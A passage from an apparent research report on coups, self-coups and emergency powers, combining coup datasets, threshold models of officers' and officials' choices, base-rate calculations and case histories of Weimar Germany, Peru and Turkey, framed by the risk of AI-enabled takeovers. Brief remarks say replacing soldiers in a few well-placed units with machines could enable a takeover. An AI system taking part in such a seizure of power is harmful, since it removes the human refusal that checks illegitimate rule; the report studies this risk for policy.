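Singh found that coups by senior officers succeed more often than coups by their juniors. He attributes this to what he calls soft power, the connections and authority that let generals make a claim of victory believable. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, tested a related idea on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They classed plotters as insiders or outsiders by whether the plotters already belonged to the political elite, not strictly by rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, counts as an outsider in the coup of 1952 but as an insider in 1954, when, as a member of the ruling junta, he pushed aside General Naguib. Insiders succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent.

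In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) objects that senior officers may simply control more force. Singh's categories weaken this objection a little, since majors and colonels command the actual fighting units and generals have to work through them. But a defence minister can post a loyal battalion far from the capital or get a plotter past the palace guards. The gap fits Singh's theory but doesn't rule out these other advantages.

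### Plotters choose their moment

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose when to strike. They wait until their prospects are just good enough to justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups therefore reflects the balance of risk and reward that plotters will accept, and is weak evidence of how strong the governments they attack are.

Suppose plotters in two countries both strike when their chance of success reaches 50 per cent, which happens every five years in one country and every fifty in the other. About half the attempts succeed in each, but the first government faces ten times as many. A researcher would therefore have to count the attempts to judge which government is safer. If plotters generally wait for the same odds, that would explain why attempts have become less frequent in the data of Baker and colleagues while the success rate has stayed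 fairly stable, at about 45 per cent overall.

Capozza's argument could also explain the gap between insiders and outsiders in another way. By the decision rule, plotters who wait for a 76 per cent chance of success stand to lose about three times as much as they could gain, while those who accept 29 per cent stand to lose less than half as much as they could gain. A general with a seat in the government has more to lose than a captain, so he may wait for better odds. This explanation assumes that plotters judge their chances well, and some of those who failed clearly did not.

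In Capozza's model, an officer's weight comes from arms, command and proximity to power. Extra people without these add nothing, so "a mass mob is not a small coup". The model's hundred equal units are a simplification, since the commander of the palace guard may count for more than ten distant regiments. Anthropic's argument that illegitimate takeovers need "many hands" should therefore be qualified, because people's positions matter as well as their number. Replacing the soldiers in a few well-placed units with machines might be enough for a takeover.

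Capozza also examines purges, which correspond to *Q*. Because the winners purge the losers, undecided officers hurry to join instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because a junta is not worth joining if officers fear it enough. Suppose the threat of a purge raises *Q* from 2 to 4 but also makes the plotters' own recruits fear that they will be purged next, so that *R* falls from 2 to −1. The threshold then rises from 0.6 to 6/9, or about 0.67, which makes recruitment harder.

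Governments face a similar limit. Capozza concludes that terror protects a regime when it is selective but topples it when it is indiscriminate. Loyal officers are safe if the ruler punishes only rebels, but if he purges loyal officers too, they might lose 3 even when the coup fails. With the other numbers at their original values, rebels would then lose only 3 more than loyal officers in a failed coup, so the threshold for joining drops from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

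### Firepower, loyalty and popular protest

Singh's critics think he leaves out too much of what happens on the ground. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, the standard guide to coups as operations, stresses speed, secrecy and tactical skill. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, which covers coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed, and that a separate presidential guard made capture less likely. Foreign troops, who do not need to guess which side the local army will take, can also affect the outcome. A blog post from Canterbury Christ Church University describes how foreign intervention helped crush a coup attempt in Benin within hours in December 2025.

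Singh could reply that capturing a president also sends a signal, because it shows every officer that the government cannot protect its leader. The statistics cannot separate the two effects, and the failed Turkish coup of July 2016 involved both. The plotters seized the state broadcaster, as they should have under Singh's theory, but failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

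Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer create the belief that the plotters have won. Luttwak agrees, writing in the preface to a revised edition of *Coup d'État* that plotters gain little from taking "the radio station" now that there are many broadcasters and social media. He also describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and observes that coups rarely succeed if plotters use them much. His view on this point is close to Singh's.

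Ghana's 1967 coup attempt fits Singh's account less well. He thinks it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the message and spread confusion among senior officers. The Strategy Bridge argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging, because the attempt ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

Beliefs about who deserves obedience can also determine which signals officers trust. In July 1944 German plotters told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Orbach argues that this stopped being credible once officers learned that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not act against him. In Japan in February 1936 some undecided officers were considering joining a revolt in Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. His order worked as a public signal only because officers already believed that nobody could defy him.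 Anderson (2016) makes a similar point about Latin America in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, arguing that a coup in a country used to them needs a different explanation from one that breaks with a long democratic tradition.

Singh is most confident about popular opinion. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he reports no evidence that public opposition deters plotters or makes coups fail. The plotters he met gave little thought to how the public would react, mostly because they assumed it would approve. He also found no link between coups and economic growth or type of government.

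Baker and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer coup attempts in countries that were richer, growing faster or more democratic. Singh himself said in the 2022 interview that governments between firm democracy and firm dictatorship are the most vulnerable. Grievances therefore probably do affect whether anyone attempts a coup, though it is unclear how. Baker and colleagues assume that people attempt a coup whenever the gains make it worthwhile, so in their model a government's strength cannot deter an attempt. In Capozza's model, plotters wait until the odds of success are good, and rich democracies might have fewer coups because those odds are rarely good there.

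The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that protest affects whether a coup succeeds. In Baker and colleagues' data, 71 of 82 attempts with broad popular participation succeeded. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, note that citizens in the streets often supported the African coups since 2020. But crowds also gather to cheer a side that is already winning. Singh notes that protesters in the Philippines, Tunisia and Egypt succeeded partly because soldiers would not fire on them and the army pushed the leader out. Protest may therefore work mainly by showing officers that defending the government would mean shooting at their own people.

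### Officials who receive an illegal decree

The same calculation applies to civil servants. Suppose a president issues an illegal decree that closes parliament and orders an AI regulator to approve a surveillance system without the legally required tests. If the official responsible signs and the decree survives, she gains *R*, perhaps through promotion. If she signs and a court or a later government reverses the decree, she loses *P*. If she refuses and the decree survives, she loses her job, which is *Q*.

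Her threshold depends heavily on whether she expects anyone to hold her responsible. If she thinks following orders will excuse her, *P* might be 1. With *R* at 2 and *Q* at 4, the threshold is then 1/7, and she signs even if she gives the decree only a 15 per cent chance of lasting. If the law makes her personally liable and courts have enforced it before, *P* might be 6 and the threshold 1/2. An amnesty she expects, such as the act of indemnity in Gross's proposal, lowers *P* again.

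An official can delay, which officers in a coup can rarely do for long. She can ask for written instructions or send the file to the lawyers. Suppose delaying lowers her payoff by 0.5 whether or not the decree survives. With *P* at 6, delay is her best choice whenever she thinks the decree has between a 13 and a 69 per cent chance of surviving. With *P* at 1, the range shrinks to between 13 and 17 per cent, because signing is then almost as safe as delaying.

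Widespread delay can stall a decree without anyone openly refusing. But colleagues cannot tell it from ordinary slowness, so it does little to change what they expect others to do. A public refusal by a senior official, a court ruling or a vote in parliament can change everyone's expectations at once, as the vote against martial law in South Korea did within hours in December 2024. Timing matters as much as content, because a ruling that comes as late as the one on New Zealand's lockdown cannot affect anyone deciding whether to enforce an order.

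## Cross-national statistics on coups, self-coups and emergencies

Every officer and official in the previous section had to guess whether a takeover would last. Researchers have counted takeovers for decades and know how often past ones lasted. They have also compared countries to see where coups happen and whether democracies decline more often under emergency rule. Their answers depend heavily on what each researcher counts.

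### Three lists of coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and rejected about 810 of them, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 were mostly plots or rumours with no open move against the government, 153 were rebel fighting, and 52 were self-coups, which they exclude because the leader himself was behind them. They distrust reports of plots partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify emergency rule. After a few additions, they counted 457 attempts, of which 227, just under half, succeeded.

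Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters of 1991, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but plotters' aims are hard to establish. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005, for instance, held elections and barred soldiers from standing. The seven-day rule suits the coordination problem among officers, who usually settle it within hours or days. But it measures lasting damage poorly, because a junta that falls in its second week counts the same as one that rules for twenty years.

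The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is the largest list of coups. It runs from 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The Cline Center (2022) counts efforts to displace the top level of the executive or of other branches of government.

According to the Illinois News Bureau, the center classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted "dissident coup" and an attempted "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup. But the event does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition, because the crowd wanted to keep the sitting president in office.

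Cline's total has grown quickly, mainly because the Cline Center reviewed other researchers' lists, not because coups became more frequent. The Center reported 1,000 events in a version covering the years to the end of 2023. Of the 161 events added since, 113 came from that review, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded, according to the Center's version history. Conspiracies account for 76 of the net increase and realised coups for only 29. The difference between the two totals could therefore be mistaken for a sudden, large rise in instability.

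Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced a third list, Colpus, which also covers the period since the Second World War. They wanted to know who the coup-makers were, what they sought and how they were connected to the ruling regime. A count treats all coups alike, although some end a regime and others only change its leader, a difference that matters when asking whether a country's laws would survive. Egypt's 1952 coup overthrew the monarchy, whereas Nasser's move against Naguib in 1954 left the new regime in place.

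All three lists probably miss some failed attempts in countries that foreign journalists rarely visit. Powell and Thyne took 77 per cent of their citations from the *New York Times*. To check for bias, they tested whether the events they could not verify came disproportionately from particular regions or decades, and found no statistically significant pattern. That is reassuring about the events on earlier lists, but the test could not detect attempts that nobody recorded.

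### Income, growth and recent coups

Powell and Thyne's list later grew to 491 coup attempts since 1950, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is about four attempts per hundred country-years. Few countries are close to this average. Bolivia had 23 attempts, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, while about half the world's countries had none. Europe accounted for only 12 of the 457 attempts in the original data.

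A recent coup is one of the clearest warning signs of another. Students at the London School of Economics analysed 150 countries between 1980 and 2024 in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* They found that predicted risk was about ten percentage points higher in countries that had had a coup in the past five years, a large difference given an average of four attempts per hundred country-years. Researchers call this the coup trap. Singh's argument about officers who remember past successes could explain it. But a country with weak courts and an overbearing army will tend to have several coups even if none of them makes the next more likely.

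The evidence on income and growth is less consistent. Baker and colleagues and Singh disagree about growth, as the previous section described. In the LSE analysis, growth and poverty predicted little by themselves, and military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor. These results may be compatible. Economic decline may lead to coups mainly by leaving a government unable to pay its army and run its institutions, as the students suggest. If so, economic measures would add little to the predictions of a model that already measures those institutions, even though income would still affect the risk of a coup indirectly.

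In the LSE analysis, stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that ruling groups in some countries use the courts as weapons. The result may also be a statistical artifact, because the model includes several overlapping measures of how democratic a country is, which can make the estimated effect of any one of them misleading. By contrast, research on democratic decline, rather than coups, found that democracies with stronger judicial constraints were less likely to start declining, and less likely to break down if they did. Courts have less power over a colonel planning a coup than over a president who respects their rulings.

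These statistics do not provide reliable forecasts. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, notes that researchers have proposed nearly a hundred explanations for coups without agreeing on a standard model. The LSE models gave Burkina Faso a high risk in 2022, the year it had two coups, but missed the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in 2023. Of the three countries, the US and Brazil are the most like those where frontier AI developers work. The students say their models measure structural conditions and cannot detect a crisis that starts with a leader's rhetoric.

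### Self-coups

Researchers disagree even more about self-coups. Goldsmith found large discrepancies between the eight international datasets he used to compile his 147 cases. Zhu found just 83 between 1945 and 2023, because he counts only leaders who use extra-constitutional means to stay beyond their legal term.

Two cases show how the definitions differ. Tunisian President Kais Saied's suspension of parliament in July 2021 was sudden and aimed at a rival institution, as Goldsmith's definition requires. But Saied did not extend his term that day, so the suspension alone does not fit Zhu's definition. Zimbabwe's amendment of July 2026 extended a president's term, but through a legal procedure that took months. Zhu might count it if he judged that it circumvented the constitution, but it was too slow and too formally legal to fit Goldsmith's definition.

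Success rates also depend on what a researcher includes:

| Events counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 227 | 457 | 50% |
| Cline Center, realised and attempted coups | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Zhu, term extensions by leaders in office | 64 | 83 | 77% |

Leaders in office would be expected to succeed more often than plotters because they already command the army and the police, but part of the gap may come from unrecorded failures. A president who sounds out his generals about a third term and then drops the idea leaves no event to count. Adding 20 such abandoned attempts to Zhu's data would lower the success rate from 77 to 62 per cent. Neither Zhu's nor Goldsmith's data extend to the failed attempt in South Korea in December 2024.

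Zhu also compared the aftermath of ordinary coups and self-coups using Polity scores, which rate countries from full autocracy to full democracy. Scores fell sharply after ordinary coups but typically recovered within two years. After self-coups they fell and stayed down. One reason may be that a leader who has rewritten the rules remains in power to defend them, while a junta often promises elections and sometimes holds them. Another may be that ordinary coups tend to hit governments whose scores are already low, so the scores have less room to fall and a recovery may only mean a return to dictatorship.

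Foreign pressure may do little to restore competitive elections after a self-coup. In an illustrative analysis, Goldsmith found that countries receiving more economic aid were less likely to hold such elections after a self-coup, a pattern that did not hold after ordinary coups. Donors may find it easier to keep funding a president they already know than to recognise an officer who has seized power.

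### How much riskier a democracy is under an emergency

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 to see whether democracies decline more often during a state of emergency. They explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the work.

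The study measured decline with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg that asks thousands of scholars to rate countries' institutions. It found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. It then matched these cases with two sources on declared emergencies and compared years with and without one, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality. A democracy under an emergency was 75 per cent more likely to decline.

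The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent rather than 75. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the difference must come from changes in the coding or the statistical model. With only 54 declines, reclassifying one or two can change the figure substantially. For example, if democracies spent a fifth of their years under emergencies, and other influences are left aside, an increase of 59 per cent would mean that about 15 of the declines happened in those years, and an increase of 75 per cent would mean about 16. If emergencies made no difference, the number would be about 11.

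A 75 per cent increase in risk is small in absolute terms when the baseline risk is low. If a democracy without an emergency has a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, the chance under an emergency is 7 per cent (4 × 1.75), or about 6.4 per cent using the first version's figure. The difference grows if the emergency lasts for years. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 4 per cent adds up to a 34 per cent chance of decline, and a yearly risk of 7 per cent adds up to 52 per cent. This supports Ackerman's emphasis on ending emergencies quickly over trying to prevent every declaration.

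Lührmann and Rooney add that when a substantial decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. That figure alone is not strong evidence against emergencies, because about 77 per cent of all declines in democracies since 1900 that had ended by 2019, with or without an emergency, ended in breakdown. The periods and methods differ, so the gap between the two figures may mean little. Democracies seem to find it hard to stop a decline once it has begun.

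### Whether emergencies cause the decline

The subtitle of the 2019 version, "States of Emergency as a Symptom and Accelerator of Autocratization", implies that emergencies may accompany democratic decline without causing all of it. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already plans to entrench himself may also declare an emergency to help him do so. After the failed coup of 2016, Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000. The powers plainly helped, but he might have found another way to remove his opponents.

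A made-up example shows how an association could appear even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose the yearly risk of decline is 10 per cent under leaders who want to entrench themselves and 3.3 per cent under everyone else, whether or not there is an emergency. If such leaders are in office in 55 per cent of emergency years and only 10 per cent of other years, then:

- the risk in emergency years is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 3.3, or about 7 per cent
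- the risk in other years is 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 3.3, or about 4 per cent

This reproduces Lührmann and Rooney's result exactly without assuming that emergencies have any effect. Adjusting for development and inequality would not remove the association, because neither measures what a leader intends. But this explains the whole result only if the two groups of years differ greatly. Some of the association is probably causal, though these data can't show how much.

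The figure could also be too low. The Israel Democracy Institute studied five formerly stable democracies that declined, including Hungary and Turkey, and found that leaders used formal emergency powers, equivalent powers under other names, and the language of emergency without any declaration. A dataset of declared emergencies would code some of those years as normal. Because the institute picked countries that had already declined, its study can show how leaders use such powers, but not how often emergencies lead to decline.

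Emergency powers can also cause crises. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which draws on 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, argues that generous emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises. If this is right, drafters who make these powers more attractive may make emergencies more frequent as well as more damaging.

The pandemic is a useful but hard-to-interpret test of whether emergencies lead to democratic decline. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies for a reason most of them had not chosen. V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline. The number of countries in decline peaked at 50 the following year, but it had been rising since the 1990s. The increase of three percentage points that Lührmann and Rooney found would also be hard to detect, because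 even if all 99 governments had been democratic, it would mean only about three additional declines in a year.

### Emergency constitutions and unlawful declarations

Governments mostly follow their own emergency rules, at least formally. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) identified 115 of the 853 emergency declarations they collected, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones.

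More surprisingly, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This may be because every extra requirement is one more rule that a government can break, rather than because second chambers provoke violations. If two prime ministers each declared an emergency after consulting only the lower house, and only one of their constitutions required the upper house to agree, only one of them would have acted unlawfully. The finding therefore may not count against requiring more people to agree.

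About 87 per cent of declarations were not identified as unlawful. If emergencies do damage democracies, they must often do so legally. Law-following AI would have had no reason to object to most of these declarations.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also asked whether emergency powers save lives, the usual argument for them. They studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, because a government cannot cause an earthquake to get more power. They scored each constitution on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and on what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They compared the number of people killed, allowing for the number affected, national income, form of government and other differences.

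More people died in disasters where the executive gained more power by declaring an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. How easily the executive could declare an emergency made no consistent difference to the death toll, but for some fast-moving disasters, such as earthquakes and floods, easier declarations went with more deaths. After severe disasters, governments with greater emergency powers also violated people's physical safety more, for instance through torture or political imprisonment.

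Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use these powers for purposes other than rescue. That is plausible, but in their results the pattern was much the same whether or not a government actually declared an emergency. If the powers themselves caused deaths, the harm should appear mainly where governments invoked them. Perhaps states that govern badly in general also tend to have generous emergency clauses. The estimates for actual declarations were imprecise, so there could still be an effect. Either way, these results don't support the idea that a government needs sweeping powers over rights and the press to handle a disaster well.

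### The number of countries in decline

Most recent declines in democracy have been slower than a coup. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025 and 18 that were democratizing. The 44 contain 41 per cent of the world's population, the highest share on record. At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

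V-Dem identifies autocratizing countries by adding up small changes in their electoral democracy scores, which run from 0 to 1. An episode starts when a country's score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the falls total more than 0.1. A country that loses 0.02 a year qualifies in the sixth year, and V-Dem then dates the episode back to the first. The latest counts may therefore rise as more evidence comes in. The count can also fall because a country's decline has ended in a stable autocracy, which is why Russia and Turkey are no longer on the list.

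The share of population depends a lot on a few large countries. The United States, with 343 million people, accounts for about four of the 41 percentage points. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify it as a liberal democracy, though it puts the country in a grey zone where the higher category is still possible. Nord and colleagues found that the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections hardly changed. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000, five after military coups and the sixth after Tunisia's self-coup.

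These are experts' judgements, and most of the experts could be too pessimistic in the same way. V-Dem allows for disagreement between its raters, but this does not correct a bias they share. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) compares the leading measures of democracy and agrees that the world has become less democratic. It describes the decline as substantial but also uncertain and limited.

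Rich democracies barely appear in the coup data, but Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States are all on V-Dem's list of countries in democratic decline. Judging by this record, people designing AI rules for these countries have more reason to prepare for a legislature that stops checking the executive than for a military coup.

### What a record without coups can prove

No military plotters have openly tried to unseat a US president since 1950. A short calculation shows that one country's record is only weak evidence that the risk is practically zero.

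If the risk of an attempt is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of no attempt in *N* years is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as compatible with the record if it would produce no attempts in *N* years at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* equal to 0.05 and solving gives a maximum *p* of about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

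Powell and Thyne's original data cover the 61 years from 1950 to 2010 and include no coup attempts in the United States. For that country alone, the upper limit on the annual rate of coup attempts is 3/61, or 4.9 per cent, which is higher than the worldwide average of about 4 per cent. The absence of attempts in those years is therefore not enough, by itself, to rule out that the United States was as coup-prone as the average state.

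Adding similar countries lowers the limit considerably. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Switzerland are all long-standing democracies without an attempt in the period. Together, these ten countries provide 610 country-years, which gives a limit of 3/610, or 0.49 per cent.

This limit is somewhat biased because the countries were picked for having no coups. France was a rich democracy in 1961 when generals in Algiers rose against President Charles de Gaulle, and their revolt fits Powell and Thyne's definition. Counting that one event raises the limit to about 4.74/*N*.

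| Record, 1950–2010 | Country-years | Attempts | Highest compatible yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Ten democracies | 610 | 0 | 0.49% |
| The same ten and France | 671 | 1 | 0.71% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true annual risk could be one in ten thousand and still be consistent with the record. But a limit of 0.49 per cent a year is high enough to matter for policy. At that rate, a given country would have a nearly 5 per cent chance of an attempt within a decade, and there would be a 39 per cent chance of an attempt in at least one of the ten countries.

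The limit also depends on how a coup attempt is defined. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the US had no attempts in the 76 years to 2025, which gives a limit of 3.9 per cent. Counting 6 January 2021 as an attempt, as the Cline Center does, raises the limit to 6.2 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that years are independent, which they are not. Sweden had much the same army, parties and prosperity in 1985 as in 1984, so the second year adds less information than an independent observation would. The 610 country-years may carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones, and the real limit would then be higher. Pooling the ten countries also assumes that they all face the same level of risk, but the United States and Denmark probably do not.

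### Why past rates may not carry over

These statistics are useful for predicting the future only if it resembles the past. The ten countries were safe partly because they were firmly democratic, and more than 90 per cent of coups have happened in countries that were not. If V-Dem is right about the United States, the country's past is becoming less useful for estimating its risk. Hungary and Venezuela were also once stable democracies, and forecasts based on those years would have been badly wrong about both.

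Past rates also depend on how plotters choose when to act, as Capozza argues. A change that improved their odds could quickly lead to an attempt after a long period without any, and no earlier rise in attempts would give warning.

Advanced AI could be such a change, since every coup in these datasets needed people to carry it out. Most of the 610 country-years may therefore be irrelevant to the risk of an AI-enabled coup. If only 2023 to 2025 resemble the present in this respect, the same ten democracies provide 30 country-years without an attempt, and the upper limit on the yearly risk is 10 per cent.

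## Case histories of legal orders that fell and legal orders that held

The datasets in the previous section record whether each takeover succeeded, but little about what officers, judges and legislators did during it. Five well-documented cases supply that detail: Germany from 1930 to 1933, Peru in 1992 and in 2022, Turkey from 2016 to 2018, and South Korea in December 2024. Each case history covers what legal instrument the leader used, whose obedience he needed, which check acted or failed to act, and how long it took. The legal order held in Peru in 2022 and in South Korea, and fell in the other three cases.

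### Germany, 1930 to 1933

The emergency powers in Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution allowed the president to suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and freedom of the press, and to use the army to restore public order. The Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament, could cancel any such measure by a simple majority, but Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve it.

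In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority in the Reichstag, used a decree to enact a budget that it had rejected. On 18 July the Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to cancel the decree. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a new decree a few days later, when no parliament was sitting to cancel it. In the September election the Nazi Party rose from 12 seats to 107.

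The Social Democrats, still the largest party, then stopped voting against Brüning's decrees because they feared that another election would help the Nazis. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 44 and then to about 60. In September 1932 deputies passed a motion of no confidence in a later chancellor, Franz von Papen, by 512 to 42, but he stayed in office. His government treated the vote as void because he had brought a dissolution order into the chamber beforehand.

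Papen had also used Article 48 that July to depose the elected government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. The Prussian ministers commanded the country's largest police force but went to court instead of resisting. Carl Schmitt helped argue the national government's side. In October the court restored some of the ministers' formal rights but left Papen in control of the police and the administration. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over the Prussian police, and within weeks he had enrolled Nazi paramilitaries as auxiliaries.

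The Reichstag building burned on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended the seven rights "until further notice" and let the national government take over the states. He had dissolved the Reichstag again on 1 February at Hitler's request, so once more there was no sitting parliament to cancel the decree. It remained in force until 1945.

Hitler then asked the newly elected Reichstag for the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. It passed on 23 March by 444 to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it. The police had jailed or driven into hiding all 81 Communist deputies, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour after Hitler promised its leader a letter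 of guarantees, which never arrived.

The table works out how the vote would have gone if some of these deputies had acted differently.

| Scenario | Deputies voting | Two-thirds | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes |
| The missing left-wing deputies attend and vote no | 645 | 430 | 444 | Passes |
| The Centre Party votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes |
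| The Centre Party and its Bavarian ally vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails |
| The missing deputies attend and the Centre Party votes no | 645 | 430 | 372 | Fails |

The arrests did not decide the result alone, but they left the Centre Party unable to block the act by itself, which gave its deputies less reason to risk opposing it. Opponents could also have tried to block the act by staying away, since two-thirds of all members had to be present. But Göring, who presided over the chamber, had the rules changed so that deputies absent without permission counted as present.

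The Enabling Act had a sunset clause that would have ended it on 1 April 1937, and it forbade the cabinet to abolish either chamber of parliament. Hitler's cabinet abolished the upper house in February 1934, citing a later law passed by the Reichstag, which by then had only one party. A sunset clause restrains a government only if the people who vote on renewal are free to refuse, and the same one-party Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939.

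The Enabling Act passed 52 days after Hitler was appointed chancellor, but ministers had been governing by decree for more than two years before that. Civil servants and judges were used to applying decrees, and the new ones carried the proper signatures. An official who asked only whether an order was validly authorized would have struggled to tell when to refuse.

### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Peru's 1979 constitution let a president dissolve only the lower house of Congress, and only after that house had brought down three cabinets. The lower house had not done so when President Alberto Fujimori announced on television, on the night of 5 April 1992, that he was dissolving the whole Congress and reorganising the courts. He had no legal authority to do this, but troops and tanks moved to the Congress building and the Palace of Justice as he spoke, and the armed forces' joint command publicly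 endorsed him. Soldiers detained several politicians and journalists.

About two weeks later, members of Congress met elsewhere in Lima and swore in Fujimori's vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president. San Román had a good legal claim, but no ministry or army unit took orders from him. Foreign governments pressed Fujimori to restore elections, and he held one in November for an assembly that would write a new constitution. A group of officers tried to remove him the same month but failed, and he governed until 2000.

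Pedro Castillo made a very similar speech shortly before noon on 7 December 2022. He announced that he was dissolving Congress, ruling by decree and reorganising the courts, and he imposed a curfew. The 1993 constitution, which Fujimori's assembly had drafted, allowed dissolution only after Congress had rejected two cabinets, and Congress had not done so. It was due to vote that afternoon on removing Castillo from office.

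Ministers began resigning within minutes. The armed forces and police issued a joint statement that cited the constitution's rule on dissolution and made clear they would not support a breach of it. Congress met early and removed Castillo by 101 votes to six, with ten abstentions. Removal required 87 votes. He set off by car, apparently for the Mexican embassy, and his police escort detained him. All this took about two hours. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

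The most obvious difference was the army's support. Fujimori had the generals' agreement before he spoke, so his broadcast described what soldiers were already doing. This was close to what Naunihal Singh calls "making a fact." Castillo announced a curfew with no one ready to enforce it, and every officer in the country soon learned from the joint statement what the others were likely to do.

Fujimori also had more public support than Castillo. In polls taken soon after Fujimori's speech, about seven in ten people in Lima approved of closing Congress. Castillo's approval was around 30 per cent and his Congress's was around 10 per cent, so a legislature's unpopularity does not by itself win support for the president who closes it. Castillo did have followers, especially in the rural south, but they had no way of reaching Lima in the two hours between his announcement and his removal. About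 50 people died in the protests that followed.

Preparation probably partly explains why the army backed Fujimori in 1992 but not Castillo in 2022. Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had spent months placing reliable officers in senior posts. Castillo had gone through some 70 ministers in under 17 months, and his attempt surprised several of those who remained. In 1992 the army was also fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, and wanted fewer restrictions. By 2022 only a remnant of the insurgency was left, Fujimori was in prison for human rights crimes, and a court had convicted several of the ministers who had backed him in 1992. Officers in 2022 therefore had less to gain from joining a coup and a clearer idea of what they might lose. Each of these differences made the army more likely to back Fujimori than Castillo, so comparing the two cases cannot show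 which mattered most.

### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

Turkey's legal order survived the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, and much of the damage came from the government's response. Five days later President Erdoğan announced a state of emergency, as the constitution allowed. Parliament approved it on 21 July by 346 votes to 115 and extended it seven times, by three months each time, before it ended in July 2018.

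Under the emergency, Erdoğan's cabinet could issue decrees with the force of law, and many of these were largely lists of names. A single decree on 1 September 2016 dismissed about 50,000 public employees. By the official count, the emergency decrees together dismissed about 125,700. People on the lists lost their jobs without a hearing, and often lost their passports too. The Israel Democracy Institute says the government also closed media outlets and removed elected regional and local officials, mainly in Kurdish areas.

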